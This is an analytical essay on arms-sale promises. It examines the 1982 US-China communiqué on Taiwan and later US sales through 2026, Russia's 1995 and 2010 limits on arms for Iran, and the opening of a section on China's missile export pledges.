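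The memo's link between arms sales and a peaceful Chinese policy has at least some basis in paragraph 6 of the communiqué, but its promise to maintain Taiwan's relative strength has none. That promise can also conflict directly with the communiqué's ceiling on arms sales. If China modernised its air force without threatening anyone, the communiqué would require the United States to hold the quality of its sales at the old level, while the memo would require it to sell better arms.

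The US government kept the memo classified until 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2020). But China probably knew roughly what the condition was. The Reagan Library's *Chinese Communique, August 1982* (1982), a folder from the files of Reagan's adviser Edwin Meese, includes talking points by an official who had worked on the negotiations. According to these, China refused to link arms sales to its peaceful intentions, and the United States would not discuss arms sales without that link. The official claimed that the communiqué "enshrined" the link. China could just as well conclude that it had limited the link to five words, "having in mind the foregoing".

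The United States also reassured Taiwan. On 14 July Lilley gave President Chiang Ching-kuo a message later known as the Six Assurances. In it the United States said that it had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales, to consult China in advance about them, to mediate between Taipei and Beijing, to revise the Taiwan Relations Act or to take a position on sovereignty over Taiwan, and that it would never press Taiwan to negotiate. Lilley was also instructed to tell Chiang that the ceiling would allow more sales than in the previous 18 months, that American intelligence would watch China's military production and deployments, and that a clearly more hostile stance by China would invalidate any understanding with Beijing.

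Shultz let Taiwan publish the assurances on 17 August but asked it not to link them to Reagan. Taiwan's foreign ministry published them but still expressed "profound regret" at the communiqué. A senior official repeated much of the language to the Senate, but successive administrations kept the exact text classified until 2020. The Congressional Research Service compares three versions and finds that the verb tenses vary, which affects what the assurances can restrain. The statement that the United States "has not agreed" to consult China about arms sales describes the 1982 talks, so a later president could start consulting China without making it false. In 2020 a State Department official said that the assurances "endure today".

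Before publication, China also asked the administration to improve the atmosphere by delaying its notice to Congress that it would extend Taiwan's joint production of the F-5E, a light American fighter. Shultz told Reagan on 15 August that a delay might be technically feasible but that considerations in Washington ruled it out. The administration would notify Congress on 19 or 20 August, before the recess. It also planned to start transferring 66 used F-104G fighters, bought from West Germany, at the end of August.

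China agreed to the communiqué even though it knew of a fighter programme that would go to Congress within days. It could reasonably expect future aircraft to be fewer and no better than those fighters, but it can hardly have believed that the United States was about to stop selling aircraft.

### The ceiling in the 1980s

The ceiling was about $820 million a year, with gradual reductions to follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Accord Clears Way for New Arms Sales to Taiwan*. That was more than Taiwan had bought in the previous 18 months, so the United States could at first increase its sales without breaking its promise.

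The Reagan administration then adopted three rules for interpreting the limits, according to Kastner and colleagues, who cite the political scientist Harry Harding. It would adjust the dollar figures for inflation, judge quality in relative terms, and apply the limits to weapons but not to transfers of technology. China had not agreed to any of these rules in the text. The inflation adjustment is the easiest to defend, because a fixed dollar limit would have shrunk quickly in real terms. Judging quality in relative terms is more doubtful, because the other side's weapons are almost always improving, and each improvement lets the seller replace an old model with a better one.

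The dollar limit seems to have held for several years. A Heritage Foundation paper from about 1986 put total arms sales since 1979 at more than $5 billion, or a little over $700 million a year. The Foundation wanted the United States to sell Taiwan an advanced fighter, so it had no reason to exaggerate existing sales. But the average includes years before the communiqué, so it cannot show whether sales were falling.

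China complained about individual sales. When the United States proposed in August 1986 to sell Taiwan $260 million worth of anti-submarine equipment, China demanded that it "strictly" carry out the communiqué, according to the Los Angeles Times article *China Demands U.S. Heed Pact on Taiwan Arms* (1986). The sale would have used about a third of the annual limit, so China was unlikely to win an argument about quantity, and the communiqué's wording on quality was too vague to help it much.

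The exemption for technology had the largest effect. Reagan had refused in January 1982 to sell Taiwan a new advanced fighter, so Taiwan set out to build one. According to a press report in the Reagan Library, Taiwan sent hundreds of engineers to American facilities for training and consultation, and American firms provided technical assistance. Taiwan would make the airframe and engine almost entirely at home and buy some other systems from American manufacturers. Officials estimated that the programme cost more than $350 million a year, over two-fifths of the ceiling. Taiwan spent much of this in its own factories, so the American share would have been smaller. But the United States was helping Taiwan obtain the kind of aircraft it had declined to sell, and under the administration's rule the training and designs did not count toward the ceiling.

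This assistance moved Taiwan towards substitution, which usually causes the supplier to lose influence. In this case the United States took part in the substitution, so it could respect the ceiling on weapons while helping to meet the need that the ceiling left unmet.

Lasater's *Future Fighter Sales to Taiwan* (about 1985) argues that the Taiwan Relations Act and the communiqué would conflict more and more as Taiwan's existing fighters aged. The Act requires the United States to make enough arms available for Taiwan to defend itself, which depends on the strength of China's forces, while the communiqué limits sales to their level around 1980. A president could satisfy both for some years, but every improvement in China's air force made doing so harder.

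### The 1992 sale of F-16s

On 2 September 1992, President George H. W. Bush announced at the General Dynamics plant in Fort Worth, Texas, that he would sell Taiwan 150 F-16A/B fighters for about $6 billion. The company built the fighters there and expected to cut thousands of jobs at the plant as orders declined. The election was two months away, Bush was trailing Bill Clinton in the polls, and Texas, his home state, had among the most electoral votes.

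The United States also had strategic reasons to sell. China had ordered Su-27 fighters from Russia, which outclassed anything Taiwan flew, and the first ones arrived that year. France was negotiating to sell Taiwan its Mirage 2000-5 and agreed to sell 60 a few months later. If the United States had refused, Taiwan would probably still have obtained a modern fighter, and a French company would have won the whole order.

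Yarhi-Milo and colleagues found only weak support for commercial and domestic explanations of the American decisions they traced. In this case, the timing and place of Bush's announcement make those explanations hard to dismiss. But Taiwan's real military need made the sale easier to justify, and the sale may have had more than one motive.

The repeated game explains why the promise failed after ten years. The sale had become more valuable because it would save jobs and stop France from taking a customer. Bush had good reason to discount the future because he might soon lose office. China's concession was worth less because the Soviet Union had dissolved in December 1991 and the United States no longer needed China's help against it. All of these changes favoured selling, even if China had kept its side of the bargain.

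The administration did not admit to breaking the promise. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China May Skip Arms Talks Over Taiwan Jet Deal*, a senior official argued that the United States had warned China in 1982 that it reserved the right to sell spare parts for the jets Taiwan already had. The official said the administration could not obtain those parts ten years later, implying that it could sell new aircraft instead.

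### Was it a breach?

China's case begins with the wording of the ceiling. The United States promised that its sales would not exceed those of recent years in quality, but the F-16 was much more capable than the F-5E or the F-104G. Many in Taiwan had hoped for the F-16 when Reagan refused to sell an advanced fighter in 1982. The sale also exceeded the ceiling on quantity, since it was worth about seven times the annual limit.

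The United States claimed the right to adjust for inflation, so the table below raises the $820 million ceiling in line with American consumer prices. It also leaves out any gradual reduction, which makes the ceiling easier to meet.

| Year | Sale or package | Value | Ceiling in that year's dollars | Value as a multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Anti-submarine equipment | $0.26 billion | $0.9 billion | 0.3 |
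| 1992 | 150 F-16 fighters | about $6 billion | $1.2 billion | 5 |
| 2011 | Arms package | $5.8 billion | $1.9 billion | 3 |
| 2025 | Arms package | $11 billion | $2.7 billion | 4 |

These multiples overstate the excess somewhat, because a government approves a large package at once and delivers it over years. The last of the F-16s reached Taiwan in 1999. Spread over the seven years from approval, the sale averages about $860 million a year, which is under the inflation-adjusted ceiling as long as the United States sold Taiwan little else. One could therefore argue, with some strain, that the United States kept to the limit on quantity. But sales averaged this way show no reduction, and the complaint about quality remains.

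The spare-parts argument is weak, because permission to maintain old aircraft does not obviously include permission to replace them with better ones. It is still partly reasonable, since the communiqué calls for a gradual reduction in arms sales, and Taiwan would have lost much of its air force if its jets had worn out. The United States could have addressed that concern with a less capable replacement if one had still been available at a reasonable price.

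A better American argument is that the promise always depended on China's behaviour. The United States maintains that China's military intimidation of Taiwan has cast doubt on its peaceful intentions, and that the expectation behind paragraph 6 therefore no longer holds. This argument fits 2026 far better than 1992. Tension between Beijing and Taipei had been easing in the early 1990s, as Bush noted when he announced the sale, and the official who defended the decision talked about spare parts rather than threats. China's new Russian fighters did trigger the instruction in Reagan's memo to preserve Taiwan's relative strength, but China never agreed to the memo, which the United States kept secret for another 27 years.

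The Taiwan Relations Act gives the president a different defence, because it is a law and the joint communiqué is a statement by two governments. When the two conflict, an American president must follow the law. This explains why a president might break the promise, but it does not show that he kept it. The Act was three years old when Reagan approved the communiqué, so his negotiators knew that American law might later prevent the United States from keeping the promise.

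The United States reneged on the wording of the promise in 1992, when it exceeded the ceiling on quality while China was still broadly keeping to its stated policy. By the rules the United States set for itself, the promise had lasted ten years. It lasted less if American help with Taiwan's own fighter counts as a violation.

China's recent conduct has changed the dispute. Its aircraft now enter Taiwan's air defence zone more than 245 times a month, compared with no more than ten five years ago, according to Taiwanese defence ministry figures cited in Bereziuk's *Reuters: Xi Jinping to urge Trump to halt arms sales to Taiwan*. China has also held war games with live missile tests. It can still claim to be "striving for" peaceful reunification, because it never promised to renounce force. But if Reagan's condition is valid at all, it was meant for a situation like this. China could answer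 that the United States had abandoned the ceiling long before, and that American weapons encouraged Taiwan to resist a settlement. The communiqué created no body to settle such disagreements.

### Why China punished the sales so lightly

After the 1992 F-16 sale, Chinese military leaders wanted a strong response, but Deng overruled them. China still withdrew from arms-control talks among the permanent members of the Security Council, and its later deliveries of missile equipment to Pakistan may have been partly a reprisal. Kastner and colleagues cite one study that links the sale to less Chinese cooperation on nonproliferation, and another that describes it as a pretext for what China wanted to do anyway. In later disputes China mostly froze military exchanges and postponed visits. When the United States confirmed the $5.8 billion package in 2011, Chinese state media called it a "despicable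 breach of faith", but the practical consequences were small.

China has been harsher with smaller suppliers. It imposed sanctions on the Netherlands and France for selling weapons to Taiwan, and both reversed their policies. In 1994 France promised China that it would not allow French companies to sell arms to Taiwan.

Kastner and colleagues use a formal model to explain China's restraint towards the United States. Sanctions would penalize American sales and satisfy Chinese nationalists. But the United States might accept the sanctions and sell anyway, which would show Taiwan that American support is stronger than it had thought. Taiwan could then demand better terms from Beijing. A mild protest avoids this risk. The model predicts that China's choice depends on the size of the sale, how committed China already believes the United States to be, and how much the discovery would strengthen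 Taiwan's bargaining position.

If this explanation is right, the threat of punishment that should have enforced the 1982 promise was never very credible. China valued its relationship with the United States and feared what a failed threat would reveal, so American presidents learned that they could sell weapons to Taiwan and keep most of what China had offered. A simpler explanation is that China was the weaker side for most of this period and could not risk a serious quarrel. The two are hard to separate with the evidence so far, but only the second predicts that China will punish sales more severely as it grows stronger.

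China responded more sharply to the December 2025 package of arms for Taiwan than to many earlier ones. It imposed sanctions on 20 American defence companies and ten individuals, and its forces held exercises around Taiwan that month. But it did not extend its response to the wider relationship with the United States, and within months President Donald Trump was in Beijing for a summit.

### The packages of 2025 and 2026

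Trump had already delayed arms for Taiwan while he negotiated with China. In the summer of 2025 he declined to approve more than $400 million in military aid to Taiwan because he wanted a trade deal and a meeting with President Xi Jinping, according to Bereziuk. In December he approved the $11 billion package, which his administration has cited as proof of its support whenever it is asked about the next package.

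That package, worth about $14 billion, includes Patriot missiles, an automated command and control system and an air defence radar (NDTV, *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump*). After meeting Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Trump said he was holding it "in abeyance" as a negotiating chip. In June he told reporters, "We're looking at that", and indicated that he planned to discuss the sale with Taiwan's president (Taipei Times, *Washington still considering arms sale, Trump says*, 2026). In August Michael McCaul, a senior House Republican, expected Trump to submit the package to Congress soon (Focus Taiwan, *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress*, 2026), but Trump did not.

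Xi's visit to Washington in September brought the 1982 text back into the negotiations. Two days before the summit, Reuters reported that Xi might raise it when he and Trump visited the National Archives. The report, which appeared in the Hindustan Times as *Xi Jinping may press Trump to halt Taiwan arms sales during US visit*, relied on three unnamed sources. China's foreign ministry said that observing the communiqués was a "necessary precondition" for stable relations.

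China's requests for a halt to both sales and deliveries go well beyond what the United States promised in 1982. Deng asked for a halt to all sales, and Reagan refused. Stopping deliveries would also break commitments to Taiwan on existing orders, which paragraph 6 does not address. China's offer to help pressure Iran is a more concrete concession than anything it gave in 1982, but the Iran crisis may end long before a promise on arms does.

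The Archives visit produced a dispute over another document, the 1951 Treaty of San Francisco, in which Japan gave up Taiwan without specifying who would receive it. Chinese diplomats made sure at the last minute that the display would not include the treaty, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Bloomberg also reported that Trump played down the arms issue during the visit (*Taiwan's envoy prods Trump administration on stalled arms sale*, The Straits Times). Afterwards, analysts thought he might delay the arms sale because he was due to meet Xi twice more in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson attributed the delay to the demands of the war in the Middle East.

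In 1982 Shultz advised Reagan against delaying the notice to Congress about the F-5E. In 2026 China got an arms sale to Taiwan delayed by many months without any public promise. Trump gives up little with each delay, and he can approve the sale whenever China disappoints him. China also risks little, since it has apparently given up nothing irrevocable in return. But neither side can rely on this arrangement for long, because each summit is a reason to wait for the next one, and that reason disappears when the meetings stop.

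The delay raises the question of whether Trump is keeping to the Six Assurances, in which Reagan told Taiwan that he had not agreed to consult China on arms sales. Trump would be consulting China if he bargained with Xi over whether to approve the sale, but not necessarily if he only waited. The Taiwan Relations Act requires the United States to judge arms sales by Taiwan's needs alone, which is hard to reconcile with using them as a negotiating chip, but it sets no deadline for any particular sale. Congress can object to a sale that the president proposes but can't easily make him propose one.

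Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections. Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, said this would not affect the timing of the package, which was "very much up to" Trump. CNA's *Taiwan sees continued US arms sale support after midterm election* reported that officials in Taipei thought the package might be delayed until 2027. Ronan Fu, a researcher at a Taiwanese government institute, expected that the United States might divide it into smaller blocks with roughly the same total. Smaller blocks could attract less attention in Beijing, though China protested in 1986 about a sale one-fiftieth the size of this package.

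Trump and Xi met for the third time in 2026 on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. According to China's account, Xi urged the United States to avoid major setbacks over Taiwan, and Trump repeated that Washington does not support Taiwanese independence. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* notes that this is the usual American formula, weaker than the statement of opposition China wants, and that the White House had not yet issued its own account. Neither government announced an agreement on arms. Fakti's *Expert: No breakthrough on Taiwan issue after Trump–Xi meeting* reported that Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, doubted the leaders had reached one and expected no decision on the package for at least another month.

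On 1 December the Congressional Research Service listed the held package among the matters for the new Congress to oversee from January. It suggested that Congress could require the executive branch to report when it holds back or delays weapons that partners have bought. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has also approved a bill to shorten the congressional review of sales to Taiwan to 15 days. That would speed up a package only after the president submits it, and this one is being held before that stage.

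Three days later, during Trump's visit to the Reagan Library in California, a reporter asked him when he would decide on the $14 billion package. "We will make a decision," he replied, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN (*140億美元對台軍售 川普：會做出決定*). Xi was due in Florida in mid-December for the Group of 20 summit, and Trump had still not sent the package to Congress.

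## Russia's promises to limit arms sales to Iran, 1995 to 2016

The United States, whose own promise as a supplier was in doubt in the dispute over Taiwan, relied on Russia's restraint in the case of Iran. Russia accepted limits on its arms sales to Iran in 1995 and again in 2010. It abandoned the first limits after about five and a half years and the second after about four and a half.

### The 1995 understanding

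Moscow agreed in 1988 to sell Iran three Kilo-class submarines, and in 1991 it signed a large arms contract that would take years to fulfil. In September 1994, President Boris Yeltsin promised President Bill Clinton that Russia would complete its existing arms contracts with Iran and sign no new ones. The promise met opposition in Russia from the start, according to *Yeltsin Promise on Iran Stirs Trouble at Home* in The Moscow Times.

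Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin recorded the details on 30 June 1995 in an aide-memoire, a diplomatic note of what governments have agreed. The text was secret, but senators quoted much of a leaked copy at a hearing in October 2000, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *A Review of Gore-Chernomyrdin Diplomacy* (2001). Russia promised not to sign new contracts with Iran for arms or the technology to make them. An annex listed every existing contract Russia still meant to fulfil, and Russia could not add more weapons or new types to those contracts. It also promised to end all arms transfers to Iran by 31 December 1999.

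These terms were far easier to check than those of the 1982 communiqué on Taiwan, which had neither a list nor a date. Without the annex, Russia could have signed a new contract and claimed it was an old one. The annex reportedly listed tanks, armoured vehicles, torpedoes, aerial bombs and the last of the three submarines, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Levies Accusations on Gore-Chernomyrdin Deal*.

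### What Russia received

The United States agreed to support Russia as a founding member of the export-control group that became the Wassenaar Arrangement. Before the summit of May 1995, Secretary of State Warren Christopher said that the sales to Iran were the only obstacle to Russian membership. Membership was an odd reward for a country that needed to sell weapons. John Barker, a State Department official, told the Senate that Washington had little leverage and was asking Russia to forgo billions of dollars in exchange for joining a group that would restrict its sales further. The Los Angeles Times' *Russia Agrees to Stop Selling Arms to Iran* (1995) noted that Russia would gain a prominent role in arms control at the expense of its struggling defence industry.

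The United States also gave Russia an assurance about sanctions. A 1992 law, which Gore had sponsored as a senator with John McCain, required sanctions on countries that supplied Iran with "destabilizing numbers and types" of advanced conventional weapons. In the aide-memoire, the United States said it was "prepared to take appropriate steps" to avoid penalties for the deliveries in the annex, as long as Russia kept its commitments.

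The main legal question in 2000 was whether this assurance was worth anything. The administration maintained that the State Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had reviewed the listed weapons before Gore signed and found that none would trigger mandatory sanctions. If so, the United States had given up very little. But in January 2000 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright wrote to Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov that without the aide-memoire Russia's sales "would have been subject to sanctions". Barker said she had meant to give a stern warning and had left out the legal nuances. He added that the government could impose discretionary penalties, such as refusing export licences. The assurance therefore had some value to Russia even on the administration's reading of the law.

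Both benefits would be largely used up within a few years. Russia joined the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996, and the United States could not easily revoke its membership. The assurance on sanctions covered only deliveries under old contracts, so it protected less after each shipment. From 2000 onwards, when the restriction was to become complete, Russia was supposed to keep refusing new Iranian orders but would receive nothing specific in return. Because the sales remained available indefinitely, the repeated game's condition for keeping a promise was unlikely to hold.

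### A confidential and non-binding text

American officials were ready in 1994 to negotiate a legally binding agreement. After consulting Russia, they settled for a political one because they doubted that a formal treaty would do more to stop new contracts. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the government to send Congress any international agreement within 60 days, but the administration argued that the Act did not apply because the text was not legally binding. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, replied that a Russian embassy official had told his staff that Moscow considered the text binding.

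The United States and Russia agreed to keep the wording confidential, but the White House published the main terms in a 1995 fact sheet, and officials later discussed them in open testimony. Keeping the text secret let both governments avoid an argument over the details. It also meant that Congress had never endorsed the assurance on sanctions, and many legislators attacked it when they read it.

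### How far Russia complied

New Russian sales to Iran fell steeply but did not stop. The Arms Control Association reports that the Congressional Research Service counted about $200 million in new agreements between 1996 and 1999. Anthony Cordesman, a military analyst who had once worked for McCain, wrote in October 2000 that the violations were minor and had "little military meaning". He attributed the fall in sales partly to American pressure and partly to Iran's shortage of money, so the promise explains only part of it.

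American officials were reluctant to declare a breach. In October 2000, State Department spokesman Richard Boucher said that, as far as the department knew, Russia had signed no new contracts for "advanced conventional arms" in five years. The 1995 promise had covered all arms, but by describing it more narrowly, the United States could overlook the smaller sales and preserve the rest of the deal. The government that obtained a promise, like the supplier that made it, can reinterpret the promise when it prefers not to end the bargain.

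The deadline was harder to reinterpret, and in 1999 Russia told the United States that it would not finish its old deliveries on time and asked for an extension. The United States refused, but Russia kept shipping weapons in 2000. Early that year Iran also began to receive five Mi-17 transport helicopters, which were reportedly not on the list. In her January letter, Albright asked Russia to stop the deliveries, account for what remained and sign nothing new, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Gore-Chernomyrdin Agreements over Iran in Spotlight* (2000). The United States was now trying to save the list rather than enforce the deadline, and Barker testified that Russia then reaffirmed that it would deliver only what the annex listed.

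### The leak and Russia's withdrawal

The New York Times published parts of the aide-memoire on 13 October 2000, less than four weeks before the presidential election, in which Gore was the Democratic candidate. Republican senators accused him of promising Russia that the United States would ignore its own law. Eleven former senior officials, mostly Republicans, said they were "deeply disturbed" that he had accepted the sale of submarines and torpedoes to Iran. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Gore-Chernomyrdin Arms-to-Iran Agreements Continue in Spotlight* (2000) reported that Chernomyrdin, by then out of office, defended the deal and accused the Republicans of "playing the Russian card".

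On 3 November, four days before the election, Ivanov informed Albright that Russia would stop observing the understanding on 1 December. He blamed the publicity, since both governments had promised to keep the text confidential. A senior American official called this a "pretext" and claimed that Russia simply wanted "freedom of action to sell arms to Iran", according to *Russia to Bow Out of 1995 Deal Banning Arms Trade With Iran* (Boese, 2000).

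Ivanov had a point, because someone on the American side had probably disclosed the text. But the administration had not published it and was still refusing to give Congress the full version. Russia had also missed its own deadline more than nine months before the leak, so the publicity may explain why it withdrew that November, but not why it had already stopped complying in full.

The change of leader is a weak explanation for the same reason. Yeltsin resigned on 31 December 1999, the day of the deadline, and Vladimir Putin took over, but Russia had already announced that it would miss the deadline. Putin did make arms exports a higher priority. The day after Ivanov's letter, he merged the two main state exporters into one company, Rosoboronexport, to stop them undercutting each other's prices. On 1 December, the day the restriction ended, he created a committee to run the arms trade and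 report directly to him (Boese 2001, *Russia Stands by Decision To Sell Arms to Iran*).

Konstantin Kosachev, a senior member of Russia's parliament, gave a franker explanation than Ivanov. He recalled that in 1995 Russia had needed support from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and normal relations with the United States. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Russia Holds Firm on Arms to Iran* (2000) reported that he called the agreement "bondage" but said it had suited Russian interests at the time and no longer did. The largest American concession may therefore have been general economic goodwill, which the aide-memoire did not mention.

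The withdrawal was also part of a wider dispute between Russia and the United States. Time's *Russia Challenges U.S. on Weapons* grouped it with Putin's opposition to American missile defence plans and his efforts to loosen sanctions on Iraq.

The United States warned that new contracts could lead to sanctions, and Clinton raised the matter with Putin in Brunei in mid-November. Ivanov answered that nobody could speak to Russia "in the language of ultimatums". Clinton had only two months left in office, so the Russians had reason to discount his threats. Russia confirmed the decision at talks in Moscow in December, and Defence Minister Igor Sergeyev visited Tehran later that month to renew military cooperation. Sergeyev had assured the Americans that Russia would sell only "defensive" weapons, but Boese pointed out that governments have no agreed definition of the term.

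### The sales that followed

Russian sales recovered after the withdrawal. Iran bought more than $5 billion of Russian weapons in the decade to 2010, including Tor-M1 short-range anti-aircraft missiles, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Russia is cutting off major arms sales to Iran*. The table compares that total with Cordesman's figure for the last years of the Soviet Union and the Congressional Research Service's figure for the years of the restriction.

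| Period | What the figure covers | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1990 | New agreements | $2.5 billion | $625 million |
| 1996–1999 | New agreements | about $200 million | about $50 million |
| Decade to 2010 | Purchases | more than $5 billion | more than $500 million |

The figures do not all cover the same thing, and Iran's ability to pay varied over the period. Still, a tenfold difference is large enough to suggest that the restriction prevented substantial Russian sales. Barker told the Senate in 2000 that without the deal Russia could have sold Iran surface-to-air missiles, which he knew Iran still wanted. Russia agreed to sell Iran such missiles, among other weapons, once it was no longer bound by the promise.

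### The S-300 contract and Resolution 1929

In 2007 Russia signed a contract to supply Iran with the S-300, a mobile air-defence system that can hit aircraft up to 195 kilometres away and ballistic missiles up to 50 kilometres away (Brady, *Russia Completes S-300 Delivery to Iran*, 2016). Most accounts put the price at $800 million. The Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Is Ready to Supply Iran With Powerful S-300 Missiles* describes an order for five systems with about 40 launchers, while Meduza's *Putin lifts the ban on sending anti-aircraft missile system to Iran* (2015) gives six systems and $900 million. The United States and Israel objected because the S-300 would make air strikes on Iran much riskier. By 2010 Russia had not delivered any of the systems.

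The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1929 on 9 June 2010 in response to Iran's nuclear programme, and Russia voted for it. The resolution banned the supply to Iran of weapons covered by the UN Register of Conventional Arms, including "missiles or missile systems" as the Register defines them (UN Security Council's *Resolution 1929 (2010)* (2010)). That definition leaves out surface-to-air systems such as the S-300, as the Hudson Institute pointed out that year.

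This did not surprise the Americans. The Washington Times (2010) reported that Representative Mark Kirk had circulated a letter in May asking President Barack Obama to have the S-300 added to the list, but that diplomats did not expect the draft to change. The sponsors may have left out Russia's most controversial contract to secure its vote for the resolution.

Russia at first read the resolution as Kirk had. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said it covered only offensive weapons and did not affect the S-300 deal, according to Military Periscope's *Missile Deal With Iran Up In The Air* (2010). But within two days of the vote, the Russian agency that oversees arms exports announced that its experts had found that the resolution did apply to the S-300 (*Russian officials confirm Iran sanctions block S-300 missile sale* (2010)).

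President Dmitry Medvedev settled the matter with a decree on 22 September 2010. It banned exports of all the weapons in the resolution and listed S-300 systems separately, according to the Kremlin notice that the Atlantic Council republished. The decree was presented as a measure to implement the resolution, but it is most naturally read as going further, because Medvedev would not have needed to name the S-300 if the resolution's "missiles" had already included it.

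### What the United States gave in 2010

Russia received several things it wanted from the United States that spring. In April the two presidents signed the New START treaty on nuclear arms. In May Obama sent an agreement on civil nuclear cooperation with Russia back to Congress, and the State Department lifted sanctions on four Russian organisations, including Rosoboronexport. The last of these steps came less than three weeks before Russia voted for the resolution, which makes an exchange plausible. But neither government published a text that tied any of these benefits to the S-300, so it is much less certain than in the 1995 case that the restriction was bargained.

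The two governments also described the ban differently, which left its status unclear. In a statement carried by Solar Daily, the White House welcomed it as "faithful and robust implementation" of Resolution 1929. This implied that Russia was meeting an obligation and that the United States owed it nothing more in return. Lavrov insisted in 2015 that Russia had acted voluntarily to help the nuclear talks. On that account, Russia could lift the ban whenever it chose.

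Trenin (2015), in *Russia's Missile Moves Explained*, largely accepts Lavrov's account. He describes the ban as the only sanction that Russia imposed on Iran unilaterally, and says Russia did so to bring Iran to the negotiating table. If that was the purpose, Iran could end the ban by negotiating seriously, which would make the ban more a way to influence Iran's conduct than a promise to a rival. However, American and Israeli pressure, which Brady stresses, clearly helped to bring it about.

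### Iran's claim against Russia

Iran was the only party with a contract it could enforce. RIA Novosti's *Tehran condemns Moscow over S-300 delivery ban* (2010) reports that Iran's defence minister, Ahmad Vahidi, accused Russia of breaking that contract and said Russia "cannot be trusted". Iran then filed a claim for $4 billion, five times the price of the order, at an arbitration court in Geneva, according to The News International's *Iran to get S-300 missiles* (2015).

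The claim made it more expensive for Russia to keep withholding the system. If Russia thought Iran had a one-in-five chance of winning the full amount, its expected loss would have been $800 million, the value of the whole contract. An award of that size was perhaps unlikely, but Russia would have faced no comparable claim from the United States for lifting the ban.

Russia's best defence in the Geneva arbitration was presumably that the Security Council had forbidden the sale, which gave it a good reason to insist in 2010 that the resolution covered the S-300. By 2015 Russia had decided to deliver the system and no longer needed that defence, so Lavrov could say that the resolution did not cover the S-300.

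### Putin's reversal in April 2015

On 2 April 2015 Iran and six powers, including the United States and Russia, agreed in Lausanne on the outline of a nuclear deal. Eleven days later Putin signed a decree lifting the ban. Medvedev had imposed it by decree, so Putin could remove it without a vote in parliament or the consent of any other government.

Lavrov (2015) justified the decision in *Statement by Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov on the Russian President's Decision*. He said that the progress at Lausanne had made the embargo irrelevant and that no UN resolution had ever restricted air-defence weapons for Iran. He described the S-300 as purely defensive and no threat to anyone, including Israel, and said Iran needed modern air defences because of the fighting around Yemen. He also admitted that Russia had lost a great deal of money and had to consider its commercial reputation.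 Putin added that Iran deserved a reward for its flexibility in the talks, according to DW's *No Russian troops in Ukraine, Putin says*.

The White House replied that it had already raised its objections. The State Department's spokesperson said the United States had concerns "separate and apart from" whether the sale would violate UN sanctions (The Iran Primer's *US Concerned About Russian Missile Deal* (2015)). This avoided the weak legal argument, but it meant the United States could do little more than ask Russia not to make the sale. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu blamed the nuclear negotiations and told Putin that the sale would encourage Iranian aggression, according to the Israeli Prime Minister's Office's *PM Netanyahu on sale of Russian missiles to Iran* (2015).

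Lavrov's argument about the talks is stronger than his critics allowed, because a sanction meant to produce negotiations should end when they succeed. But when Russia gave up its leverage in April, the talks had produced only an outline, and Iran could still have refused the final agreement, which the parties did not conclude until July. The title of a 2015 analysis by OSW, a Polish research institute, states the critics' view: *Russia is undermining the nuclear agreement with Iran*.

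Putin's return to the presidency does not explain the decision well. He had been president when Russia signed the contract in 2007 and prime minister when Medvedev banned the system. After he became president again in May 2012, he left the ban in place for almost three years.

Russia's relations with the West had changed far more. The United States and the European Union imposed sanctions on Russia in 2014 over its actions in Ukraine, and France suspended delivery of the Mistral ships. Russia was no longer receiving much of whatever goodwill it had earned by restricting sales to Iran, and further restraint was unlikely to restore it because the sanctions were over Ukraine. The 1995 concession had expired on schedule, whereas Russia lost the later one in a dispute unrelated to Iran.

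By then, Russia also had more to gain from selling the missiles. Iran would become a large market if the nuclear deal ended sanctions, and Russia wanted to enter it early. DW's *Moscow to deliver missiles to Iran* (2015) reported that, at the time of the decree, Russia was starting to exchange grain, equipment and construction materials for Iranian oil in a deal worth about $20 billion. This was 25 times the price of the S-300 contract, and delivering the missiles would help repair relations with Iran. Kozhanov (2015) therefore found the reversal predictable, although its timing was a surprise.

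### Five years without the S-300

Russia completed the delivery by November 2016, according to Brady. The ban had lasted from September 2010 to April 2015, and Iran waited roughly another year for the missiles. It received them more than five years after Medvedev's decree and about nine years after ordering them.

There is a reasonable case for counting the restriction on S-300 sales as a success if it was only meant to delay Iran's acquisition of the missiles. While Iran lacked them, the United States and Israel could threaten air strikes more credibly, which may have strengthened the Western side in the nuclear talks. By the time the missiles arrived, Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme.

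The ban's own effect is harder to establish, because Russia had already withheld the system for three years before the decree, without any public promise, and might have continued to do so. Medvedev's decree replaced an indefinite delay with an official refusal. This made the policy clearer to Washington, but it also gave Iran a definite breach of contract to take to arbitration.

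## China's missile and nuclear export pledges to the United States

China, the counterpart in the dispute over Taiwan, was the supplier in another series of bargains with the United States. Between 1991 and 2000 it promised three times to limit its missile exports, and each time the United States lifted or waived sanctions in return. Reports of new transfers followed each promise within a year. But China appears to have kept its 1997 promise about nuclear trade with Iran.

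### The Missile Technology Control Regime and the M-11

In April 1987 the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, agreeing to restrain exports that could help another country build a missile able to carry a 500-kilogram payload 300 kilometres. Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, explains that the range was based on the Soviet Scud-B, the most widely exported ballistic missile, and the payload on an estimate of the lightest nuclear weapon a country could build on its first attempt. Members should almost always refuse to export Category I items, which are complete missiles, their major subsystems and the equipment to produce them. Category II covers lesser components, materials and technology.

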